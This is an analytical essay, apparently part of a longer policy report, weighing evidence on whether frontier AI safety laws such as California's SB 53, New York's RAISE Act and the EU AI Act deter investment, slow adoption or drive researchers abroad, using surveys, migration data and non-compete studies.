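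Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital regulation isn't the main reason Europe has fallen behind. She blames the lack of a truly single European market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract enough skilled immigrants. A startup expanding from France to Germany faces another language and another set of national laws, while one in Ohio can sell to the whole United States.

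Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed both regulation and these other causes in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He criticized the number and complexity of the EU's technology laws. He also found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and that close to 30% of the European startups that became worth over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad.

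Electricity prices probably matter less than people assume, at least for training. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 35 days, each using 1.2 kilowatts including cooling. They would use about 100,000 megawatt-hours, which costs $7 million at $70 per megawatt-hour and $17.5 million at two and a half times that price. The $10.5 million difference is about 6% of the cost of renting the chips at $2 per chip per hour. A developer might worry more about whether it can get a grid connection at all.

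The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Act can't have caused a funding gap that was already wide by then, or most of the departures Draghi counted. It could still have widened the gap. The Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends strengthening Europe's capital base and getting large corporations more involved, which fits Bradford's explanation, although the Commission has an obvious reason not to blame laws it proposed.

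The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If a law drives away 20% of foreign investors, a country where they lead half of funding rounds loses 10% of its rounds, while one where they lead a tenth loses 2%. Europe's dependence on American money therefore makes any law that deters American investors more damaging. A government could reduce the loss by changing the law or by building up its own investment funds, and building up funds might do more for startups even if the law is partly at fault.

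### What AI investment data can show so far

No study has yet measured the causal effect of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's duties for general-purpose models on investment in frontier developers. The laws are too new, and all three present problems for difference-in-differences:

| Law | Adoption | Start of duties | Problem for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | All the leading American developers do business in California, so none is unaffected |
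| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended in March 2026 | January 2027 | Developers don't yet have to comply |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force as part of the AI Act since August 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The duties also cover foreign developers that sell in the EU |

Investors have reacted little to the RAISE Act so far, but that is weak evidence of how they will react in 2027, because they also reacted little to the GDPR until the EU began enforcing it.

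Research on earlier stages of the AI Act gives no consistent answer. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied health care over six years spanning the EU's announcement of the Act. They counted newly approved AI medical devices and patent filings, and also considered venture funding. They found no lasting, statistically significant change in most of the data, although in one set of figures the averages for EU and other countries differed. But Europe already regulated medical devices heavily, so an extra law may have mattered less there than it would elsewhere.

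Across all industries, the number of new AI startups did fall in the EU relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act. However, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a boom centered on American companies, and in a comparison of the two regions that boom could easily be mistaken for an effect of European law. Neither result concerns companies that train frontier models.

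AI funding totals are also very unstable. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Suppose that Europe's AI companies raise €10 billion in a year, €7 billion of it in one deal. If that deal closes in January instead of December, the first year's total falls by 70%, and a law that took effect that autumn will appear to have caused a severe drop in investment.

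The results also depend on how Europe is defined. According to the same paper, companies providing computing infrastructure received about 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when the data is limited to the EU's 27 members. A single entry in the wider data accounts for most of the difference. In the 27 members, investment had not risen above its 2021 level. That may support the founders who signed the open letter, but it is weak evidence against the AI Act because 2021 was an unusually good year for startups of all kinds.

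Investments in individual companies give some idea of how much regulation investors will tolerate. Nvidia bought its stake in Safe Superintelligence after California had passed SB 53, and Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is preparing to sell shares to the public while asking for stricter laws. Anthropic is the better test because its revenue is far above the threshold for additional duties, while Safe Superintelligence has no revenue and so has only the basic ones. But this evidence covers only a few successful companies and leaves out any that never started or that chose another country.

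The location of a company's headquarters is also a poor measure of whether it is avoiding a law. A developer that moved from Paris to Texas would still have to follow the EU's AI Act unless it gave up its European customers. Startups may still prefer to be near investors and engineers, which for most of them meant being in the United States long before the Act.

### Why a boom doesn't show that a law is free

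According to the European Commission, AI has attracted nearly half of the world's venture capital, and investors have kept funding American developers since California's law took effect. This doesn't prove that the law did no harm, as supporters of regulation sometimes claim, because funding might have grown even faster without it. If funding for developers doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion in the year after a law took effect, but would otherwise have reached $210 billion, the law would have reduced investment by $10 billion. Similarly, a fall in funding after a law took effect would not prove that the law caused it.

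Funding data are also too crude to show the cost of a disclosure law. Take Summit, the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, and suppose investors value it at $400 billion. If paperwork costs it $10 million a year indefinitely, and investors discount future money at 10% a year, the law reduces Summit's value by

$10 million ÷ 10% = $100 million,

or 0.025%. If its value moves by 2% on an ordinary day, that is $8 billion, 80 times as much. Even a rule that cost Summit $330 million a year in delayed sales would lower its value by $3.3 billion, or about 0.8%, still less than an ordinary day's movement.

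The boom therefore rules out only very large effects. If California's law had made frontier AI a bad investment, funding for companies there would have collapsed, and it hasn't. The law could still have reduced investment by several billion dollars without anyone being able to tell. For modest laws, estimates based on staff time and delays are more informative than funding totals, even though those estimates rest on many assumptions.

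Investors may also react to laws that don't exist yet. A developer's share price might fall because investors expect Congress to require government approval of models, or rise because they expect it to override state laws. Comparing share prices before and after laws took effect would miss both reactions.

### Whether safeguards increase trust and adoption

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues instead that safeguards can help the industry by increasing trust, which its report says recent incidents have damaged. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If greater trust secured even 1% more of that gain, it would be worth £4 billion a year, far more than any paperwork would cost. The report's opening chapter cites no study showing that safeguards have this effect.

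Surveys seem to support the committee. In a 2026 survey of more than 2,300 Australians, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). In another survey, from Melbourne Business School, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that came with assurances, such as adherence to international standards. These answers may not predict behavior, though, because people often say they would pay more for safe or ethical products that they then don't buy.

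The Melbourne survey also found that 90% of Australians did not know of any law, rule or policy on AI in their country, and a safety law can hardly reassure people who don't know about it. In Government News' *Mandate for stronger AI regulation*, Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust in AI, says that people who think safeguards are adequate are considerably more likely to trust and accept AI. She concludes that governments should publicize their rules. But the correlation may arise because people who already like AI are more inclined to think the safeguards are adequate.

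Using AI may also lead people to trust it, rather than trust leading them to use it. A 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman found that people who use AI more also trust it more. Trust was 87% in China, 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the United States. Americans trust AI least of the four, yet they use it at work more than Europeans do. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used it for their jobs, compared with 36% in the UK and an average of 32% in six European countries, according to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*. Euronews (2026) reports a similar gap among companies, with 34% using AI in the United States and 20% in the EU. People evidently use AI a good deal without trusting it, perhaps because their employers expect them to.

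Americans spend about twice as large a share of their working hours using AI as northern Europeans, and about three times as large a share as Germans, French and Italians. It would be a mistake to attribute this gap to regulation. Sweden and the Netherlands are under the same AI Act as Italy, so something else must explain the difference within Europe.

Randomized experiments give better evidence because chance decides who hears about which rules. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe whether they would use an imaginary app that reads their email and helps them write. They varied where the app stored data (the EU, the United States or Hong Kong), and therefore whose privacy law applied. Participants were eight to eleven percentage points more willing to use the app when it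 stored data in the EU rather than Hong Kong.

Much of that difference may reflect feelings about Hong Kong's government rather than its privacy law. The comparison between the EU and the United States is more useful, and the gap there is about four or five points. That is still a worthwhile advantage, but the app was imaginary, and reading someone's email raises more obvious privacy concerns than most uses of AI. People deciding whether to use a chatbot may care less about its developer's plan for preventing a biological attack, because the plan protects the public in general rather than them in particular.

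Companies may react differently from their customers. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, showed more than a thousand American managers different proposals for regulating AI. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, but they also became less willing to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on working out a strategy and less on training staff or buying software. However, the proposals would have regulated the managers' own companies, and a law that covered only developers might reassure managers without giving them extra work.

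Data on what companies did are less conclusive. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. AI adoption was lower where digital markets were heavily regulated, particularly in industries that depend most on digital technology. This is a correlation, and the rules measured date from before 2021, so the result doesn't concern the AI Act. Over the period, legal uncertainty and worries about ethics and privacy became less important as obstacles to adoption. A lack of data, expertise or compatible systems became more important, and a developer's published safety framework won't lead a company to adopt AI if nobody there knows how to use it.

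The theoretical model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests when the committee could be right. In the model, regulation produces both safe AI and trust if users can tell whether regulators are effective and the rules don't cost too much to enforce. Users who can't tell might trust a weak regulator or ignore a good one. Public audits and incident reports could help them judge, as long as somebody explains the results in plain language.

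No study has tested whether a safety law for frontier developers leads people or companies to use more AI. Such a law could also protect adoption, even if nobody had heard of it, by preventing an accident that would have led hospitals and banks to switch off their AI systems. Surveys and experiments can't measure that benefit, because it depends on accidents that never happened.

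## Whether regulation drives researchers away

Critics of AI rules often warn that a rule will make research slower or costlier, that developers will then move projects to a country without the rule, and that researchers will follow. A country loses people only if all three happen. If developers moved 10% of their projects and half the researchers on those projects moved too, the country would lose 5% of its researchers.

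Some rules burden research more than others. The paperwork that costs Summit $10 million a year barely affects its researchers' work, but Amodei's proposed waiting period would affect it a great deal, because for 60 to 90 days they couldn't use their newest model to improve the next one.

The AI Act gives developers little reason to move projects, because it covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. British copyright law gives them a reason to train models abroad, because it covers copying in Britain but not training in other countries. A safety law that applied only to training within a country's borders would also give developers a reason to move training abroad.

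Staff may stay where they are when a project moves. Researchers operate training chips over the internet, so a developer can move a training run from Britain to Norway without relocating any engineers. If the laboratory closes, some of its staff will take other jobs in the same city.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The newest large count of AI researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in the field. It treats the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as their country of origin.

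| Share of researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Of those of Chinese origin, working in China | 57% | 69% |

The fall in the American share doesn't mean that researchers left. The conference accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), an earlier edition of the same project. It accepted 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, about 60% more authors worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, and more than three times as many worked in China.

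The United States also keeps most of the people it trains. Carnegie Endowment found that 89% of researchers with American undergraduate degrees work in the United States, while Europe keeps 60% of those it trains. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

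A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. But China doesn't depend on people who return from abroad. The Hoover Institution, a think tank, studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, so American or European laws can't have driven them away.

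### Movement into and out of the EU, the UK and the US

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring moves. It uses data from the company Zeki on AI "authors and inventors" outside China, whom Zeki identifies from work such as research papers and new models. The data run from 2010 to 2025. For each country, the report gives arrivals minus departures as a 12-month average, apparently per month. Multiplying the 2025 averages by 12 gives the net movement over a year:

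| Country | Authors and inventors | Net movement in a year | As a share | Under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.14% | No |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +0.18% | No |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | −0.06% | Yes |
| France | 18,820 | +1 | about 0 | Yes |
| Spain | 9,170 | +31 | +0.34% | Yes |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | −0.27% | No |

The gains and losses only partly fit what critics of the AI Act might expect. Germany, which is under the Act, lost a few people, and Britain, which is not, gained some. But Spain is also under the Act and gained more than Britain relative to its size, while Canada, which is outside it, lost more than Germany. The numbers are so small that a single new laboratory in Munich could turn Germany's loss into a gain.

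Before-and-after comparisons also give the critics little support. The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe was slightly more attractive to top researchers as a place to work in 2025 than in 2022, although the AI Act had come into force between those years. Europe did worse on the study's other measures, and two of its leading universities, ETH Zurich and Oxford, dropped off the list of top institutions. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only a few months by then, so most of these researchers had chosen their jobs before the duties began. Britain has no such law, so the same comparison cannot be made there.

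In the United States, the net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, a 92% drop. California's law can't explain this, because its duties began in January 2026, after the data end, and Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* dates the start of the decline to late 2022, almost three years before Newsom signed the law. The AI Index describes the decline as fewer people moving to the country, but its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the decline may come from more people leaving.

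LinkedIn's data, which Stanford HAI also reports, cover people with AI skills more broadly. In 2025 the United States had a net gain of 1.2 such people per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Luxembourg, an EU member, had the largest gain, at 5.2.

### Visas, research funding and pay

In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A developer that brought in 100 researchers this way would pay $10 million, as much as Summit's paperwork costs in a year. If fewer foreign researchers joined Californian developers in 2026, the fee would explain the drop at least as plausibly as SB 53.

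Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in visa renewals for Chinese researchers from 2018, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and customs officers searching researchers' devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. More Chinese researchers now stay in China, and the Carnegie Endowment says the likely reasons are tighter American visa rules and the ease of finding a job in China's own AI industry.

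Cuts to American research funding are another cause. Associated Press journalist Adithi Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* that physics PhD graduates left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. Canada, France, Belgium and Finland are publicizing the scientists they have recruited from American institutions. Three of those four countries are in the EU, so strict digital laws evidently don't deter a scientist who wants stable funding. However, most of the people in her article don't work on AI, and nobody has a nationwide count of departures.

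Surveys of intentions exaggerate how many researchers leave. In a March 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, about 75% said they were considering leaving the country, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. Far fewer will go, because moving means finding a job and a home and often persuading a spouse.

AI jobs pay more in the United States. BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*, a summary of a study by the consultancy BCG, puts the average American AI salary at $267,000, compared with $158,000 at Canada's Cohere and $127,000 at France's Mistral. These figures don't account for differences in taxes, rent or seniority. BCG also surveyed 40 technology recruiters, and only 3%, or about one recruiter, said that policy significantly increased departures. It is unclear from the summary whether "policy" included AI regulation.

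BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) infers from growing inflows of highly skilled workers that pay, opportunity and the depth of the local industry still outweigh "policy headwinds". But it covers many professions, and growth in inflows can't show which of those attractions mattered most.

The evidence on computing power and colleagues is less direct. Sheehan and Zhuang note that until five or ten years ago, Chinese researchers who wanted to work at the forefront of AI had few opportunities at home. Chinese companies now train leading models, so these researchers can do that work without moving abroad or using a second language. If access to frontier work matters this much, a law that stopped large training runs in one country could drive researchers out of it. A duty to publish a safety framework would not give them the same reason to leave, because the work could continue there.

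### Michigan's change in employment law

The best evidence that a law can move inventors comes from non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for a year or two after leaving a job. Michigan's courts did not enforce these agreements until 1985, when the legislature reversed the policy, apparently by accident. An accidental change is less likely than a deliberate one to be a response to a trend among inventors that researchers could mistake for an effect of the law.

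Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found that inventors in Michigan changed employers less often once companies could enforce noncompete agreements. They used difference-in-differences to compare these inventors with inventors elsewhere, and allowed for changes in the state's car industry.

Some inventors avoided non-compete agreements by leaving the state. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, studied the same reversal and found a brain drain from states that enforce non-competes to states that don't. According to Michigan Public's *Non-compete clauses contribute to Michigan brain drain, study says* (2015), highly talented workers became about twice as likely to leave as their counterparts elsewhere. Even a doubled departure rate can be low. If ten in every 1,000 inventors would normally leave each year,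 doubling that rate would still leave 980 in the state.

Mueller, in *How Reduced Labor Mobility Can Lead to Inefficient Reallocation of Human Capital*, tracked about half a million American inventors as several states changed their laws on non-compete agreements. After a state made the agreements easier to enforce, inventors were 67% more likely to move to another industry, and those who moved because of the agreements became 30% less productive. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also used changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, especially the most novel kind. An AI law could similarly reduce a country's frontier research without anyone emigrating, if researchers moved to robotics or finance.

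These studies show that inventors respond to law, but they offer little support for the claim that safety rules drive researchers away. Michigan's reversal took a freedom away from employees, who could regain it by moving to another state. A frontier AI law puts duties on the employer, so a researcher who moves from San Francisco to Austin for the same company gains nothing. Michigan's earlier policy, which helped the state keep its inventors, also restricted business by stopping companies from enforcing contracts their employees had signed.

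A safety rule would resemble the Michigan case more closely if it restricted the researchers themselves. The strictest law Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would require security clearances for staff, which the US government normally grants only to citizens. Foreign nationals hold about 38% of AI jobs in the United States, according to BestHub. If every researcher needed a clearance, developers might have to dismiss more than a third of them, and employers abroad would be eager to hire them. Legislators could avoid most of this loss by requiring clearances only for the few employees who can copy a model's weights.

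### Whether safety rules attract staff

Some researchers want their employers to face stricter rules. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a public letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They signed even though OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that they felt strongly about it.

The letter is weak evidence of what the average employee thought. These companies employed many thousands of people, and those who opposed the bill or had no opinion had no reason to sign. Some signatories had already left, possibly because they were unusually worried about safety. Signing a letter is also much easier than changing jobs.

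Two years later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Of her more than two dozen sources, some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

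The sources are unnamed, and frightened employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, claimed that concern rises with seniority. If so, the worried employees would be among the hardest to replace, but someone who resigns over safety may overestimate how many colleagues agree. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors, so a law that bound them all might persuade someone like him to stay.

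Safety rules can also make some jobs more secure. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February. A company would find it harder to disband a team whose work the law requires. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which may make developers there more attractive to people who expect to disagree with their managers. The same rules might put off researchers who mainly want to build stronger models quickly. Neither the letter nor the Axios report shows which group is larger.

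### The data a study would need

No study has isolated the effect of a frontier AI law on where researchers live or work. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) shows how to build part of the data such a study would need. It matches American PhD dissertations with their authors' later publications, detects moves abroad from the addresses on those publications, and checks the results against job histories that some scientists have posted on ORCID, a public register of researchers.

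That method works poorly for studying frontier developers. The study's main analysis includes only graduates with at least five matched publications, and a scientist who joins OpenAI may stop publishing. A study of AI laws would need dated job histories from payrolls or professional networking sites, showing each person's employer, location, role and visa status. It would also need records of declined job offers, because a law might deter newcomers without making anyone leave.

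Researchers could follow the French study and compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after New York's law takes effect. Comparing countries would not be enough, because the laws apply to developers wherever their staff work. If the full duties drive people away, the companies above the threshold should lose more staff, particularly to employers that the law doesn't cover. But only a handful of companies are close to the threshold, so one popular manager leaving with a team could distort the result.

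A modest effect on emigration would be hard to detect even with complete records. Suppose 10,000 people do frontier research in the United States and 3% of them normally emigrate each year, which is 300 people. A law that increased departures by a tenth would add 30. But departures would typically differ by about 25 from one year to the next by chance alone, so a study that compared the year before the law with the year after couldn't reliably distinguish the law's effect from chance.
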